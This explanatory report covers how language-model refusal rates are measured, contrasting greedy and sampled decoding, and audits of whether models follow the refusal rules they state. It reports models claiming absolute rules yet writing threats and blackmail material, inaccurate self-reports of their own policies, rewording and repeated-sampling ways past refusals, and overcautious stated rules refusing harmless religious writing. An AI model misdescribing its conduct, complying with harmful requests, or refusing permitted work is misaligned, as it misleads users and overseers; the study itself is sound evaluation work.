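# Stated and Actual Refusals in Language Models under Rephrasing and Repeated Sampling

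## What a refusal rate measures

Chat assistants run on large language models, which are programs that generate text by predicting it. Developers train these assistants to decline certain requests, such as help with building a weapon or defrauding someone. Testers check this training by sending a model a list of harmful requests and counting the refusals. The refusal rate is the percentage of test answers labeled "refusal". It depends on the model, but also on how many answers the tester draws for each request and how the software picks each word, so two testers can send the same list to the same model and report different rates without either making a mistake.

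People tend to use "refusal rate" for several different quantities, and these can give different results for the same model, as an invented example shows. Someone asks a chat assistant for a sick note in the name of a doctor who has never seen them. A tester first asks the model whether it would write forged medical notes, and it answers that it would not. That answer is a stated rule, meaning what a model says it would do with a kind of request when asked to describe its own policy. The tester then sends the request itself once, with all randomness switched off, and gets a refusal. Next the tester sends the identical request a hundred times under ordinary chat settings, and 30 of the answers contain the note. At 30% per try, a person who tries ten times has about a 97% chance of getting the note at least once.

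A question about policy is a different prompt from a request for the note, and the model's reply to one can't be calculated from its reply to the other. The only way to check whether the stated rule matches the model's actual replies is to compare them request by request. The other three results all measure the same underlying probabilities, so they are related arithmetically.

### How a model produces an answer

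A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The network gives each word a score: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software picks a token and adds it to the text, then the model computes new probabilities for the next position, and this repeats hundreds of times for a long answer.

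Models produce refusals through the same process. According to Jurafsky and Martin, in the last stage of training developers give the model a request with two possible continuations, one that people accepted and one they rejected, and adjust the model towards the accepted one. If the request is about embezzling money, the accepted continuation is a refusal. This training makes a refusal more likely, but not necessarily certain.

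Greedy decoding chooses the most probable token at every step, which here is "all". Testers usually request it by setting the temperature parameter to 0. The same model given the same text should then return exactly the same string each time, although commercial services show some variation even at temperature 0.

Sampling means drawing each token at random from the model's probabilities, so that "the" comes up about a third of the time. Temperature sets how far the draw spreads beyond the likeliest tokens. The software divides every score u by the temperature T before it applies softmax:

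probability of token i = exp(u_i / T) / (sum of exp(u_j / T) over all tokens j)

At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 and that of "that" falls to 0.02. At 0.1 "all" has a probability of 0.95, so sampling is close to greedy decoding. At 10 the four words have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27.

A seed is the starting number from which a computer generates its random draws. The same seed with the same settings gives the same draws, so a tester changes the seed to get a fresh run. Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so changing the seed has no effect. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026), a study of models that pass text through the same layers several times, used greedy decoding for nearly all its results and notes that a seed then "gives no spread". In its check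 with sampling, one small model limited to a single pass had an average refusal gap, as the study calls this score, of 0.029 over three seeds, with a low of −0.024. The same model's score under greedy decoding was 0.133.

People who use chat products mostly receive sampled answers. Jurafsky and Martin say that practitioners avoid greedy decoding with large models because it produces generic and often repetitive text. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, however, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) describe greedy decoding as the dominant setup in research on how well models withstand harmful requests. They grant that it is convenient and deterministic but object that it does not match the settings in which people use chatbots.

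### The compliance probability and the rates built on it

The compliance probability, p, is the chance that one sampled answer to an exact wording of a harmful request provides what was requested. Each rephrasing of the request has its own p.

A refusal rate also depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose that a single token decides whether an answer refuses or complies, and that the model has only two options for that token. If the probability of complying is 0.02 at temperature 1, the softmax formula gives about 0.0004 at temperature 0.5 and about 0.125 at temperature 2. A probability of 0.6 becomes 0.69 at the lower temperature and 0.55 at the higher one. Lowering the temperature pushes each probability towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, and raising it pulls each probability towards one half. A refusal rate from sampled answers therefore means little unless the temperature is reported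 with it.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, define the same quantity for a related problem, in which developers have tried to remove information from a model. They sample an answer and apply a function that returns 1 if the answer leaks the information and 0 if it does not. The result is 1 with probability p. Greedy decoding gives what they call a point estimate, a single output in place of the whole distribution of possible answers.

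In a refusal test, a model or program called the judge labels each answer as refusal, partial help or compliance. Its mistakes carry over into every rate calculated from those labels. For simplicity, the calculations below assume that each answer is either a refusal or compliance and that the judge is always right.

A model complies with a given request with probability p. The sampled average is the mean of p over all the requests in the test, and the refusal rate under sampling is one minus this average. A tester estimates this average by drawing many answers to each request and counting the share that comply. The any-of-k rate is the share of requests for which at least one of k answers complies. If each try starts a fresh conversation, the tries are independent, so all k answers to a request refuse with probability (1 − p)^k. The expected any-of-k rate is the mean of 1 − (1 − p)^k over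 the requests.

Many papers report an "attack success rate". The term covers both of the rates just defined, since it can mean the share of attempts that produce the unwanted output or the share of requests for which a tester obtains it within several attempts. Beyer and colleagues want researchers to distinguish the two kinds of test. In what they call a "single-trial" test, the tester settles on one prompt and judges one answer to it, usually a greedy one, while in a "many-trial" test the tester keeps querying until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out.

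### A hundred requests

Suppose a test has 100 requests, and p is the probability that the model complies with a given request. For 90 of the requests p is 0.02, for 6 it is 0.3, and for 4 it is 0.8. Assume for now that greedy decoding returns the more likely outcome, so the model refuses when p is below one half and complies when it is above.

| Requests | p | Compliances, one greedy answer each | Expected compliances, one sampled answer each | Expected requests with a compliance in ten sampled answers |
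|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.02 | 0 | 1.8 | 16.5 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| All 100 | | 4 | 6.8 | 26.3 |

The same model can have different refusal rates depending on how the tester measures them. With one greedy answer per request, the rate is 96%. With sampling, it averages 93.2%. If the tester draws ten answers per request and counts only the requests the model refused every time, the rate is 73.7%.

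The number of times each request is sampled determines which requests contribute most to measured compliance. With one sampled answer per request, half of the expected compliances come from the four requests that the model usually grants. With ten, well over half of the requests with at least one compliance come from the group of 90, each of which looked almost perfectly safe. A small p shared by many requests adds little to the average compliance rate but accounts for most of the any-of-k rate once k is large. With a hundred tries per request, the model would refuse only about 12% of the requests every time.

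The average compliance rate is not enough to compute the any-of-k rate, the share of requests that get at least one compliant answer in k tries. Applying the average of 0.068 to every request gives 49.4% refused in all ten tries, far below the true 73.7%. This calculation overstates the any-of-k rate because it spreads the risk from four high-compliance requests over all hundred. The same error occurs whenever the probability of compliance differs between requests and k is at least two.

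A related measure, the flip rate, is the share of requests whose label changes at least once across repeated answers. For one request and k answers, its expected value is 1 − (1 − p)^k − p^k, because the label stays the same only if all the answers are refusals or all are compliant. With ten sampled answers per request, the flip rate here is 25.9%, almost the same as the any-of-ten rate of 26.3%, because few requests get ten compliant answers. The two rates would differ widely in a test made up mostly of requests with p near 1, because nearly every request would get at least one compliant answer but few labels would change.

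### When greedy decoding overstates refusal

In the example, greedy decoding overstates the model's refusal rate by 2.8 points, but it can also understate it. Suppose there are 20 requests with p = 0.6. Under the same assumption, the model complies with all 20 under greedy decoding, but with only 12 on average when one answer is sampled per request. The refusal rate is then 0% with greedy decoding and 40% with sampling, so greedy decoding makes the model look worse than it is in ordinary use. Even with two sampled answers per request, the model complies at least once on only 16.8 of the 20 requests on average.

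Greedy decoding rounds each request's compliance probability p to 0 or 1. This drops a compliance probability of p when the model usually refuses the request, and a refusal probability of 1 − p when it usually complies. Greedy decoding overstates the refusal rate exactly when the dropped compliance probabilities add up to more than the dropped refusal probabilities. In the test of 100 requests, these sums are 3.6 and 0.8, which gives the gap of 2.8 points. In the test of 20, they are 0 and 8. For the two tests combined, the sums are 3.6 and 8.8, so the refusal rate over the 120 requests is 80% under greedy decoding and 84.3% under sampling.

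Greedy decoding thus overstates refusal only when most of its rounding error comes from requests that the model usually refuses. This is true of a well-trained model facing plainly harmful requests, because the probability of compliance, p, is small for nearly every request and greedy decoding rounds it down to zero. It may not be true of a weakly trained model or a model under an attack that usually works.

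Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the same point about tests in general, using questions that a model answers "true" or "false" in a single token. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions between one third and 1, its average score is two thirds at temperature 1. At temperature 0 the average rises to three quarters, because the model always gets a question right if its chance was above one half, and three quarters of the questions meet that condition. If the chances are instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, lowering the temperature to 0 leaves the average at one half but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Testers sometimes lower the temperature to get steadier numbers, but Miller advises against it unless they are studying the lower temperature itself.

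### The likeliest token and the likeliest outcome

In Miller's example, the rounding is exact because a single token with two possible values determines the outcome. A chat answer has many tokens, and greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most likely outcome.

Suppose that the first token determines whether the model refuses, and that refusals always open with "I", which has probability 0.40. Compliant answers open with "Sure" (0.25), "Here" (0.20) or "Of" (0.15). Compliance has a total probability of 0.6, but "I" is the most likely single token, so greedy decoding refuses. If the 20 requests with p = 0.6 all followed this pattern, they would show 100% refusal under greedy decoding instead of 0%, and the error would change sign. Greedy decoding can also comply when refusal is more likely overall, if refusals have many openings and compliance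 has one.

Some evidence suggests that refusals are more uniform than other answers. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), which proposes a method for keeping refusals intact at high temperature, counted 91 greedy refusals by the model Qwen2.5 on a set of harmful prompts, and 87 of them began with "I'm sorry, but I". Refusals are less uniform under sampling. On prompts that models refused under greedy decoding, 43% of samples at temperature 2 departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those samples still refused in other words, and the rest merely stopped matching a known refusal phrase, so a different opening does not by itself show that the model complied. Temperature 2 is also well above the setting of 1 that testers commonly use for sampling.

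Tests of ability show the mismatch more clearly. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, gave models questions in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, once with greedy decoding and 16 to 128 times with sampling at temperature 1. On one school arithmetic problem, 89% of Qwen2-7B-Instruct's 128 sampled answers were wrong, so the rounding rule would have predicted a wrong greedy answer, but the greedy answer was right.

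Greedy decoding scored higher than the sampled average on most of their benchmarks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 58.5% with greedy decoding and an average of 31.8% over 128 samples. GPT-4-Turbo solved 89.6% and 84.1%, respectively. The main exception was AlpacaEval, a collection of mostly simpler open-ended instructions.

If compliance is treated like a correct answer, these results point in the same direction as the second example, where greedy decoding understates refusal. They don't settle the question for refusals, because one bad draw anywhere can break a program, whereas a refusal often depends on the first few words. Still, a judge that scores answers on how usable their help is will give a lower score to one garbled by sampling, so part of the ability effect may carry over to harmful requests that are technically hard. Finding the size and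 direction of the gap requires measuring refusals on the same requests under both greedy decoding and sampling.

### Estimating the probabilities

Testers can no longer choose greedy decoding for some commercial models. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a developer sets temperature to anything but the default. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* says that support for parameters like temperature differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models. A post in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message saying that only the default temperature of 1 is supported, and advises users of GPT-5 mini to leave the setting out.

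Each sampled answer from such a model is a random draw. With one answer per request, the average over many runs gives the right sampled refusal rate, but any single run may be off. In the test of 100 requests, a single run would typically land about 1.9 points above or below 93.2%. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing test results, warns that under sampling, one model's results can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two different models.

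Miller divides the uncertainty into a part that comes from sampling the answers, which shrinks as the tester samples more answers per request, and a part that comes from the choice of requests, which only more requests can reduce. If the 100 requests are a sample from a larger pool, the standard error of the refusal rate is about 2.5 points with one answer per request and 1.7 points with ten. More answers per request cannot bring it below 1.6 points. A tester who treated ten answers to each of 100 requests as 1,000 separate observations would get 0.8 points, which is too small because answers to the same request are not independent.

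Greedy results are fully subject to the second kind of uncertainty. Beyer and colleagues report that commonly used sets hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and they recommend an exact binomial interval to show the resulting uncertainty. For 96 refusals out of 100 greedy answers, the 95% interval runs from about 90% to 99%. The sampled figure of 93.2% lies inside that interval, so a tester who compared greedy answers to one set of 100 requests with sampled answers to another could easily miss a real difference between the two decoding methods. Using the same requests for both removes most of that noise.

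A few answers per request give a decent average across requests, but a much less precise estimate for any single request. Scholten and colleagues use the same family of binomial bounds to set an upper limit on p after n sampled answers. If all n answers are refusals, the limit at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 26% for ten answers, 3% for a hundred and 0.3% for a thousand. For each of the 90 requests with p = 0.02, a tester who draws ten answers has an 82% chance of seeing only refusals, and one who draws a hundred still has a 13% chance.

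## Models tested against the rules they state

An audit from April 2026 compared four models' descriptions of their own refusals with their actual behavior. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. All four came out in 2024 or 2025 and now have successors. o4-mini is a reasoning model, which means it generates intermediate steps in text before it answers.

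The audit asked each model for its policy on 45 categories of harmful request, tested it separately on requests from those categories, and measured how often its responses matched its stated policy. It covers 47,496 observations. On a scale from 0 to 1, o4-mini scored 0.800 for consistency with its own rules, and the other three scored 0.545 or less.

### How the audit turns a policy into a score

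The audit first gives a model the name of a category of requests, such as "Surveillance and privacy violations", and asks five questions. The model must say whether it refuses such requests by default, list the conditions under which it refuses and those under which it complies, and state whether phrasing changes its response. For the fifth question, it completes a fixed sentence with its rule, the main condition and any exception. The instructions ask for testable criteria and warn the model that a test will follow.

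DeepSeek-V3.1, acting as judge, then sorts each set of answers into one of four types. Under an absolute rule, the model refuses everything in the category. Under a conditional rule, it refuses by default but complies in stated circumstances, such as when the user proves they have a copyright holder's permission. Under an adaptive rule, the response also depends on how the request is framed. Under GPT-4.1's stated policy, for example, it refuses to explain unauthorized surveillance but may give more technical detail to someone with a professional or academic purpose. The judge labels a policy opaque if it is too vague to sort or if the model does not describe it at all. o4-mini's whole reply about hate speech was a one-line apology, and 13 of its 45 policies were opaque.

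The models' stated rules differed widely in type. The judge labeled 76% of DeepSeek's rules and 80% of Llama's absolute, while most of GPT-4.1's were adaptive. All four models had the same type of rule in only 11% of categories.

In a separate behavioral test, each model answers each request once, at temperature 0, with only a short instruction to be a helpful assistant. The audit takes most of its requests from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which contains ten unsafe instructions per category and twenty reworded versions of each. The rest come from XSTest and OR-Bench, which mainly test whether models refuse harmless requests that look harmful. A program labels the answers by searching for refusal phrases. If an answer contains such a phrase but is long, a language model classifies it as a refusal or as compliance.

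The stated rule gives a prediction for each request. An absolute rule always predicts refusal. A conditional or adaptive rule predicts refusal unless the request meets one of the stated exceptions, and the SORRY-Bench originals generally state their aim without any such excuse. The self-consistency score for one model and one category is then:

self-consistency score = (answers that match the prediction) / (answers scored)

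GPT-4.1, for instance, stated an absolute rule against threats and intimidation. It refused in 72 of the 207 scored answers in that category and complied in the other 135, so its score is 72/207, or 0.348.

The audit sorts violations into three types, according to the rule the model broke. In the first, which accounts for 82% of the 14,072 violations, the model claims an absolute rule against a request but complies anyway. In the second, the model sets conditions for complying, then complies when the user hasn't met them. Llama said it would supply copyrighted text only with evidence of permission or a legitimate claim of fair use, then gave song lyrics to a user who offered neither. In the third, the model says it will comply only if the request is framed in certain ways, then complies without that framing. GPT-4.1 said it would give unauthorized legal advice only in hypothetical, fictional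 or academic contexts, then drafted a lease for a user's actual house.

| Model | Self-consistency score | Refusal rate, original requests | Refusal rate, reworded requests | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.800 | 94% | 75% | 1,307 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.545 | 67% | 23% | 1,879 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.294 | 66% | 14% | 4,103 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.245 | 56% | 19% | 6,783 |

The refusal rates in the table come from one answer per request at temperature 0, on SORRY-Bench requests only. They fell for every model when the wording changed, by 19 points for o4-mini and by 37 to 52 points for the others. For an absolute rule, this fall largely determines the score, because only about ten of the roughly 200 scored requests in a category use the original wording. No category kept a perfect score across the models once the audit included the rewordings.

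An "always refuse" rule covers every answer the model might give, so a single greedy answer that complies with a request disproves it. A greedy refusal is much weaker evidence that the rule holds, and sampling could turn up violations in categories where the models looked consistent.

### Broken rules and harmless requests

DeepSeek stated an absolute rule against "Religious proselytizing" but complied with all ten original requests in that category. One request was for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism as a path to enlightenment, and DeepSeek wrote a warm invitation to explore the religion. With the rewordings included, DeepSeek scored 0.021 for the category. Llama also stated an absolute rule and scored 0.014.

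This is hard to see as a safety failure. People write such posts every day, and the user asked for nothing deceptive or coercive. The mistake is in the stated rule, under which the model would refuse for no obvious reason. The audit's discussion largely agrees, noting that developers train models to help with religious writing and that most of it is harmless.

The audit's category names probably encouraged the overclaiming. Xie and colleagues call the proselytizing category "Religion Promotion", which is more neutral. The audit also changed their "Financial Advice" to "Risky financial advice" and their "Legal Consulting Advice" to "Unauthorized legal advice". Refusal is a reasonable prediction for advice labeled "unauthorized", but the requests in that category include one involving a routine lease.

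Some of the labels are also narrower than the requests filed under them. All four models claimed an absolute rule on "Dangerous advice: animal poisoning", a category that Xie and colleagues call "Animal-Related Crimes". Its requests include one about catching endangered fish and another about hunting tigers, both harmful but unrelated to poison. Under a label about burglary, GPT-4.1 lost a point for advising someone who wanted to claim part of a neighbor's yard. The audit reports a manual check of the five lowest-scoring categories, which found that the requests fit their labels. That check can detect misfiled requests, but it doesn't test whether a model would have stated a weaker rule if given a more neutral label.

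Other violations are harder to excuse. GPT-4.1 complied with 135 of 207 requests under "Threats and intimidation", where the SORRY-Bench prompts seek material such as threatening messages and blackmail. If those responses were labeled correctly, the model wrote material it should have refused regardless of its stated policy.

The self-consistency score treats both kinds of mismatch alike. A model could raise its score on religious writing by saying that it helps with such requests, which would make it more honest but no safer. In principle, a model that said it would write threats for anyone, and then did so, would get a perfect score. Xie and colleagues designed their categories so that users of the benchmark could disregard the ones they consider permissible. A tester looking for safety failures has to decide which categories to disregard before counting violations, and the [ranking of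 categories by the size of their gaps] depends on that decision.

### Why a model's statement and its behavior can differ

A model generates a description of its policy the same way it generates any other answer, rather than by looking up a stored rule that also controls its refusals. It learns to decline a request for a threatening letter from training on prompts of that kind, and it learns to describe itself from training on questions about itself. This process doesn't guarantee that the description will match the refusals.

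*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a related finding that models' descriptions of themselves barely matched how people rated their behavior. A poor fit with human personality categories could not explain this, because the questionnaire was built from traits that language models actually show. The proposed cause is that the later stages of training give models a consistent way of presenting themselves as helpful assistants without making their behavior match it.

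A second difficulty is that the audit's questions concern a category rather than a specific request. Given "Religious proselytizing", a model has to infer what people might ask for, and its stated rule may reflect the worst cases. The test then covers about 200 specific requests that the model did not see when it stated its rule. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) avoids this by showing the model the exact request and asking whether it would refuse.

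In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how much information about a test helps models predict their own behavior. They asked models how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user pushes back, and compared the predictions with measured rates. They tested twelve model configurations on nine evaluations. The average correlation between prediction and behavior was 0.04 when the models saw only a description of the situation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions.

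More detail therefore helped only modestly, and the improvement had little to do with self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar gave the models the same test questions and asked how "capable AI agents in general" would behave. Those answers predicted each model's behavior slightly better than its answers about itself did, with a correlation of 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted it better still, with a correlation of 0.35. So a statement such as "I always refuse this" may describe how a typical assistant ought to behave more than how the model itself behaves.

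Models also predicted rates of harmful behavior about 15 points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. This fits the audit's most common violation, in which a model claims to refuse everything and then complies. The comparison is indirect because Blandfort and Pawar studied sycophancy, rule-breaking by agents and similar behaviors, not refusals across harm categories.

A model's stated dispositions can differ from its behavior even when the test closely matches the question. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) took statements from a questionnaire and built scenarios around the same dispositions, and people checked that each scenario fit its statement. Across 25 models and four personality traits, the models' agreement with the statements poorly predicted what they did in the scenarios.

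Models can report some of their tendencies accurately, however. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which models trained to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking when asked. In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for each feature, and the models could report those weights without first observing their own choices. Both trained tendencies were narrow, and a refusal policy built up from many examples across dozens of topics may be much harder to summarize.

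*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that models' answers to detailed questions predicted their behavior about as well as people's stated intentions predict theirs, but only when the questions and the test were in the same session. In separate sessions, the link disappeared for sycophancy but held for a measure of honesty. The audit separates its policy questions from its behavioral test, so a model's earlier answers can't influence its behavior in the test. This is the right setup for judging stated rules because someone who relies on one will usually send the request in a new conversation.

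### How far the scores can be trusted

According to the audit, its fixed questions may push models towards firmer commitments than they would otherwise make. The form requires one rule per category, and the judge treats the answer "none" to the question about exceptions as a sign of an absolute rule. But models can list exceptions on the form, and GPT-4.1 did so in most categories. The format alone therefore can't explain why DeepSeek and Llama claimed absolute rules so often.

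A pilot version of the questions could be used to measure the effect. It first asked the model to name one request in the category that it would answer and one that it would not, then to explain the difference. After naming an acceptable request, a model can't easily claim to refuse everything in the category. If DeepSeek stated far fewer absolute rules under that version, much of its low score would come from the questionnaire.

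The number of requests behind each score also varies, which makes the ranking of the models less certain. GPT-4.1 had a perfect score for copyright under its adaptive rule, but this came from refusing ten original requests. The other models were scored on a larger set that included rewordings. DeepSeek and Llama scored 0.07 and 0.08 under conditional rules, and o4-mini scored 0.59 under an absolute rule. GPT-4.1's score of zero for religious proselytizing also came from ten requests.

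The violation totals suggest that this pattern is widespread. SORRY-Bench has ten requests in each of 45 categories and rewords each one twenty ways, for a total of 9,000 reworded requests. With one answer per request at temperature 0, GPT-4.1's refusal rate of 23% means it complied with nearly 7,000 of them. The audit counts only 1,879 violations for GPT-4.1. The model's overall score of 0.545 therefore probably combines absolute rules tested mostly on rewordings with adaptive rules tested mostly on originals.

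The animal category allows a fairer comparison of the four models, because the stated rule there was absolute and the same for all four. o4-mini scored 0.72, GPT-4.1 0.31, DeepSeek 0.27 and Llama 0.21. o4-mini still has the highest score, but GPT-4.1 is much closer to the bottom two than in the overall scores.

o4-mini has an advantage of its own, since the audit leaves opaque policies out of its score. In one check, the audit compared the models only on the 32 categories in which all four had stated a usable rule, and the ranking stayed the same. In another, it multiplied each score by the share of policies that were not opaque. This lowered o4-mini from 0.800 to 0.568, barely above GPT-4.1's unchanged 0.545.

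Even that narrow lead depends on which model judges the policies. DeepSeek sorted the policies and was also one of the models audited, so GPT-4o sorted all 180 again. The two judges agreed on 86.7% of the policies overall, and on 43 of 45 for each of the three models other than o4-mini. DeepSeek had also classified similar shares of its own and Llama's rules as absolute. These results make it unlikely that DeepSeek favored itself.

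Most of the disagreements concerned o4-mini. GPT-4o labeled 13 of its policies opaque that DeepSeek had labeled absolute, which would bring the opaque total to 26 of 45. If o4-mini still scored 0.800 on the rest, its penalized score would drop to about 0.34, well below GPT-4.1's. o4-mini follows its stated rules better than the other models, but it may state a usable rule for fewer than half of the categories.

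The second judge checked only the rules, not the labels on the answers, and some of those labels may be wrong. The refusal phrases in the audit's worked examples are in English, but a quarter of the rewordings are translations. If a model declines in Tamil, a program that searches for English phrases may find no refusal in a long answer and record compliance. The language-model judge would not receive that answer, because the program passes on only answers that contain a refusal phrase.

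Encoded requests, which make up another fifth of the rewordings, could cause a similar error. Xie and colleagues found that most models answered these with nonsense, and the researchers counted it as refusal because it gives the user nothing. A search for refusal phrases could count it as compliance. When Xie and colleagues compared labeling methods with human judgments, keyword matching reached an agreement of 37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The fine-tuned judge used for their main results reached 81.

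Suppose that GPT-4.1 gave no help with 67% of the translated and encoded requests, the same as its refusal rate on the originals, and that the program labeled all of those answers as compliance. These errors would account for about 30 of the 44 points by which its refusal rate fell. The actual error is probably much smaller, since some of the answers do comply. In the audit's Chinese-language example, GPT-4.1 wrote the political post the user wanted.

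SORRY-Bench's own results give another reason for caution about the size of the fall. Xie and colleagues tested eight older models on the same kinds of rewording, with one answer per request, mostly sampled at temperature 0.7. Averaged over all twenty rewordings, the largest fall in refusals for any model was about 22 points, and two models refused more often than before. The audit found falls of 37 to 52 points. Differences in models, decoding settings and the treatment of nonsense could each explain part of the gap. The audit also found that handling partial answers more strictly or leniently changed its scores by at most 0.008, but this check covers only answers that the program recognized as mixed, not those it confidently mislabeled.

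The audit counted a request to o4-mini as refused when a content filter run by Microsoft's Azure service blocked it. This is reasonable for measuring the safety of the whole service, since the user gets no help either way, but less suitable for checking whether a model follows its own stated rule, because the model never answered. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, counted such blocks separately and found them in 2% of cases. A similar share would hardly change o4-mini's score, but filters differ between services.

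These problems make the exact scores unreliable, particularly for GPT-4.1 and for the rewordings, but the basic finding holds. The original English requests avoid the translation and encoding problems. With one greedy answer per request, DeepSeek complied with about a third of them and Llama with 44%, although both had stated absolute rules for at least three quarters of the categories.

### Rules written by developers

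*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tests models against the guidelines their developers publish, rather than rules the models state themselves. This avoids testing a rule that a model invented when asked, and it tests a commitment the company has made. *SpecEval* also covers much more than refusals, including whether a model shows empathy or avoids preaching.

One study took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and had GPT-4.1 write test prompts for them, keeping 20 per statement. Sixteen models answered the 2,360 prompts under greedy decoding. In the main comparison, a model from each developer judged its own answers against its developer's rules, on the reasoning that a company's models should at least satisfy the company's own judge. The share of answers judged to follow the rules was 0.816 for Anthropic, 0.759 for OpenAI and 0.64 for Google.

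These figures aren't directly comparable with the audit's scores or with each other. Each developer's document has different requirements, and the one used for Google was the rules from Sparrow, a 2022 research project. Ahmed and colleagues also chose prompts to produce a range of good and bad answers, so the scores don't estimate how often a model breaks its rules in ordinary use.

Published rules can be badly worded too. OpenAI's guidelines told models to help prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and disclaim expertise. When models explained how to perform CPR in an emergency, the judges marked them down for being too specific. Ahmed and colleagues considered the answers sound and blamed the rule's wording. As with DeepSeek's rule on religious writing, the recorded violation resulted from a flaw in the rule.

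## Models asked to predict their own refusals

Predicting the answer to one request is easier than stating a rule for a whole category of requests. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Tanay Gondil of Purdue University shows a model a request and asks it to predict whether it will refuse and to rate its confidence and the request's harmfulness, each from 1 to 5. The model then receives the same request in a new conversation with no record of its prediction.

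The 300 requests cover ten topics and five harm levels: clearly safe, edgy but benign, borderline, likely harmful and clearly harmful. There are 100 borderline requests and 50 at each other level. The clearly harmful ones come from AdvBench, an existing set of harmful instructions. Gondil adds two paraphrases of every request, which makes 900 wordings for most models and 1,070 for Llama. All the refusal rates are based on one answer per wording, and the paper doesn't report the temperature or any other decoding setting.

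Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its own behavior correctly for 95.7% of wordings, Claude Sonnet 4 for 93.0%, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for 88.9% and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for 80.0%. These figures look much better than those in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026), the audit of stated rules described above, where the best score was 0.800.

### Sensitivity and bias

Accuracy mixes two abilities. A model has to tell the requests it will refuse from those it will answer, and it has to avoid leaning too far towards either prediction. Gondil separates them with signal detection theory, a method from the study of human perception. The hit rate is the share of refused requests for which the model had predicted refusal. The false-alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it had also predicted refusal. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5)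 is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Sensitivity d' and bias c are then:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Suppose two models each refuse 100 requests and answer 100 others. Model A predicts refusal for 90 of the refused requests and 10 of the answered ones, so its d' is 2.56 and its c is 0. Model B predicts refusal for 98 and 31, which gives a d' of 2.55 and a c of −0.78. They separate the requests about equally well, but model B leans towards predicting refusal. Model A is right 90% of the time and model B 83.5%. If the test had 20 refused requests and 80 answered ones, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, model A would still score 90% but model B would drop to about 75%.

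| Model | Accuracy | d' | c | Share of predictions at confidence 5 | Accuracy at confidence 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | +0.33 | 85.4% | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 | 65.2% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | +0.18 | 87.0% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 | 79.1% | 76.3% |

Llama resembles model B. It has a higher d' than GPT-5.2 but lower accuracy, because it predicts refusal too often. On requests it consistently refused, 98.9% of its predictions were right, compared with only 68.7% on requests it consistently answered, where it wrongly predicted refusal for nearly a third of them.

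Llama's published figures are not quite consistent. Its d' and c imply a false-alarm rate of about 22%, but the rate on the consistently answered requests alone is 31%. Recalculating with 31% gives a d' of about 2.8, which is still higher than GPT-5.2's, so the conclusion about Llama still holds.

### How much of the accuracy comes from easy requests

Always predicting compliance would do fairly well on this test. The paper's error counts and signal detection figures imply that Sonnet 4.5 refused about 24% of wordings, Sonnet 4 about 26% and GPT-5.2 about 40%, so this guess would be right about 76%, 74% and 60% of the time. Sonnet 4.5's own predictions made about 82% fewer errors than this guess, Sonnet 4's about 73% fewer and GPT-5.2's about 72% fewer. By this measure, GPT-5.2 predicts itself about as well as Sonnet 4 does. Its accuracy is lower because it refuses and complies in more even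 proportions, which makes its behavior harder to predict.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, correct their scores by subtracting the score of a dummy predictor that knows only the overall distribution of the model's behavior. They do this because a model whose answers change in only 5% of cases can otherwise score 0.95 by always predicting no change.

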